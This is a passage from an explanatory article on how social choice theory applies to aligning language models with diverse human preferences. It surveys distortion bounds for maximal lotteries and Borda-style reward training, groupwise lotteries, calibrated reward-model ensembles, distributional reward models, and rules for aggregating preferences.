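The example above leads to a lower limit that applies to every rule. Suppose there are 100 responses, one of them special. Thirty percent of people value the special response at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 70% value it at 0 and the others at 0.195. Every pair still splits evenly, so the comparisons don't show which response is special, and a guess will almost certainly miss it. The loss is then close to a factor of 0.30/0.136, or 2.2. Making the first group smaller, and lowering the second group's values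 to keep the comparisons even, brings the factor up towards

(*η*/2) × (1 + e^(−*η*)) / (1 − e^(−*η*)),

which is 2.34 when *η* is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion than this for every number of responses. The maximal lottery achieves it exactly.

Training on a single score does worse than the lottery. Without a limit on drift, it selects the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion can reach about *η* when *η* is large. Gölz and colleagues also prove that this distortion never exceeds the square of the lottery's.

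| *η* | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the maximal lottery | Upper limit for the Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees are better when people make more mistakes, because the mistakes contain some information about strength of preference. People choose almost at random when they hardly care, and err less the more they care. When *η* is very large, almost everyone picks the response they like better, however small the difference, so their choices contain little of this information.

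The lottery's guarantee follows from the fact that nothing beats it. When *η* is 4.6, a person's chance of choosing X over Y exceeds 50% by at most

4.6 × (0.25 × value of X − 0.107 × value of Y).

Let X be a draw from the lottery and Y the best response, and average over everyone. The lottery wins at least half of these comparisons, so the average of this expression can't be negative. The lottery's average value must therefore be at least 0.107/0.25 = 43% of the best response's, a distortion of at most 2.34. The Borda winner might lose to the best response head to head. We know only that it does at least as well as the best response against the responses in the sample, so the proof has to compare both with the sample and applies the factor twice.

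### From worst cases to practice

Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". It protects developers who know nothing about their population, but it doesn't measure how often real annotators resemble the worst case. A rule with a better guarantee can still do worse for a particular group. Suppose the five annotators make no mistakes. The three who prefer A value it at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other two value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. The lottery selects A, with an average value of 0.6, while the Borda score selects B, with an average of 0.94.

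The ratios also depend on where zero is. If every value in the two populations were higher by 1, the averages would be 1.30 and 1.136 instead of 0.30 and 0.136, and the ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.14. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that *η* is the same for everyone. These assumptions supply the comparison between people that Sen showed is necessary.

Their most alarming result concerns training that must keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose *η* is 4.6 and C makes up 99% of the responses sampled for comparison, with A and B splitting the rest equally. Ninety-six percent of annotators value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A wins 4.6% of its comparisons with C and B wins 4.9%, so B gets a slightly higher score than A. If the original model almost never produces C, the requirement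 to stay close to it keeps C rare, and training mostly shifts probability from A to B. Yet A's average value is 0.21 and B's is only 0.04, and A wins 70% of comparisons between the two. In the worst case, the loss from this kind of mismatch between the sampled responses and the original model's grows exponentially with *η*. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before, because it compares A with B directly.

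In this example, annotators mostly judge a response that the model would hardly ever give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this mismatch. It studies training with clipped scores and concludes that the standard method is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Developers can reduce the mismatch by sampling comparisons from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when there is no mismatch.

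The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between the answers of two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can be unlimited under some uneven ways of choosing pairs, so they worry that Chatbot Arena compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Answers that depend on the user

If half of users give X a value of 1 and Y a value of 0, and the other half do the reverse, every lottery over the two has an average value of 0.5. Choosing the option based on the type of user can raise the average to 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore train one system to use different lotteries for different users.

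Developers can't solve a separate game for each group, because the groups overlap. A user may be both a student and a parent but gets only one answer. Brodkey and colleagues' method combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to and adjusts them after each comparison. With enough data, it achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

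A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case in one respect, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. The method also requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and it can't improve on the worst-case bound if those groups are unrelated to what people want.

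### Several reward models instead of one

Preference datasets often don't record who made each judgement, so developers may not know which annotators have similar preferences. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit several reward models to anonymous data and give each a weight. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

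Two reward models are enough to represent the five annotators' rankings. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 40%. If developers train a separate language model on each and choose between the language models at random, using these weights, users get A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A maximal lottery would always give A, while strong training on a single score would give B about 95% of the time.

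The ensemble can be small for the same reason a poll can. If we picked 25 annotators at random and gave each a reward model, the ensemble's shares would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the population's. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of *ε* grows only in proportion to 1/*ε*. But finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known exactly, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

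The method trains the reward models one at a time. The first learns to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response, each later model learns from the remaining errors, and the method readjusts the weights after adding each model. It was tested on four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. The average share of annotators who chose the majority response ranged from 63% to 84% across the datasets. In one dataset, the annotators were scoring models.

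Two to four reward models were often enough to match the shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the improvement levelled off at around six. The models' rankings of 100 responses to each of 50 prompts differed substantially.

A single ranking is an easy baseline to beat because it counts as predicting 100% for the majority response in every pair. Even a perfect ranking therefore has a large error on a 60–40 split, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry score can predict 60% for that pair. But a language model trained strongly on that score will still nearly always give the higher-scoring response, so the comparison with a ranking is fair if the trained model's behavior is what matters.

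A more serious limit is that many different ensembles can fit the same data. Two equally weighted reward models, one ranking A B C and the other C B A, are perfectly calibrated to both the divided population and the mixed one, but in the mixed one they would represent two camps that don't exist. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true groups from anonymous pairwise data, and aim only for an ensemble that fits.

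An ensemble might also contain a reward model that reflects extreme views. In a nearly perfect ensemble, models that disagree with annotators more than about five times as often as the best single model can provably have at most a quarter of the total weight. Developers can remove these models, but the guarantee then allows a typical error of up to 25 percentage points.

### A range of scores for each response

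Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a single reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model predicts the mean and spread of a normal distribution. In another, it assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Training adjusts the distributions so that a score drawn at random for the preferred response is likely to exceed one drawn for the other response.

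A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. Researchers tested two such models on a public dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. One model predicted a normal curve for each response, and the other assigned probabilities to a fixed set of scores. To measure hidden disagreement, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses' average scores. For the normal curves, this share was 89% with only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. For the fixed set of scores, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. A developer who didn't know that the dataset mixed two standards could have noticed the drop.

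The spread can also make the system more cautious. Suppose one response has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the higher average, but the lowest 1% of its scores fall below −2.65, while the lowest 1% of the second's fall below −0.16. Ranking by this 1% point places the second response higher. The "cautious" rows in the table use this method.

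| Reward model | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious ranking, both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The benefit therefore came from how the developers chose to use the distributions. Caution makes sense when a low score means danger, but when it means only that a few people dislike a joke, ranking by the lowest 1% of scores lets them veto it.

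The method also learns only from separate comparisons, and it treats the scores of two responses as independent draws. It can't show whether the people who like one response dislike the other, and it can't distinguish the mixed population from the divided one.

### Asking annotators for more

A second comparison from the same person would tell those two populations apart. Among people who prefer A to B, only a third also prefer B to C in the mixed population, while all of them do in the divided one. Developers would have to record that both answers came from one person, but they wouldn't need to know who.

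*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows what one or two comparisons per person can reveal when each person's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features. One comparison per person identifies the response with the highest average value, but not how unequally people would benefit. Two comparisons per person determine the full distribution of weights in the population, as does one comparison if people also indicate whether their preference is strong.

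The result about average value is compatible with the example of the two populations because Ge and colleagues scale everyone's list of weights to the same length, which in effect adds the assumption that nobody cares more than anyone else overall. They also assume that researchers can find a pair of responses to test any combination of features.

Another option is to show people three responses and ask which is best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that these choices can reveal whether people who value one response highly also tend to value another, which pairwise choices can't. It also gives an efficient way to estimate these correlations.

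Response times could help measure how strongly people care without any extra questions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a model from psychology in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. In the first of the two populations with evenly split comparisons, 59% of the choices of X come from people who care strongly, compared with under 1% of the choices of Y. Choices of X should therefore be faster in the first population, and choices of Y faster in the second. Echenique and colleagues show that response times can be used to recover the average preference even if annotators are anonymous and disagree. Standard datasets don't yet include response times. Long responses take time to read, and careless annotators can be quick, so the method would need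 testing on the kind of text that annotators judge.

### The choice that remains

Random answers don't suit every question. A user who asks twice about the dose of a medicine should get the same answer both times, even if the annotators disagreed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that one policy for everyone may be better when truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues, who proposed the ensembles, think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing public opinion on a highly contested issue.

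These methods are also harder to train. In Nash learning, the opponent changes as the model improves. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a simple form of self-play may be unstable, and they developed a more stable version. For ensembles, training time grows in proportion to the number of reward models, and developers must also store and run the resulting language models.

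Halpern and colleagues suggest four ways to use an ensemble: show users several answers, merge the answers into a consensus, let users pick the model that suits them, or sample by weight. Letting users pick avoids aggregation altogether for a private letter or a recipe, though it may also reinforce their existing views. Individual choice doesn't work when one decision affects many people, such as how to allocate kidneys or donated food.

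*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions of this kind. Even if developers know each person's preferences, they need a rule for combining them. One rule is to pick a participant at random and do what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences under this rule, and it respects unanimous preferences. The paper proves that, if values are weighted sums of features, a single model can have the same expected effect on each participant as the random choice, so the rule doesn't require a separate model for each person. Another rule is to maximise average welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose.

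The rules can disagree in the earlier example of two people who could receive 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 each. Picking one person at random and following their preference never selects 4 each. Maximising the total while guaranteeing each person at least 3 selects 4 each if the guarantee applies to what people actually receive, but not if it applies to what they can expect before a coin toss between the other two options.
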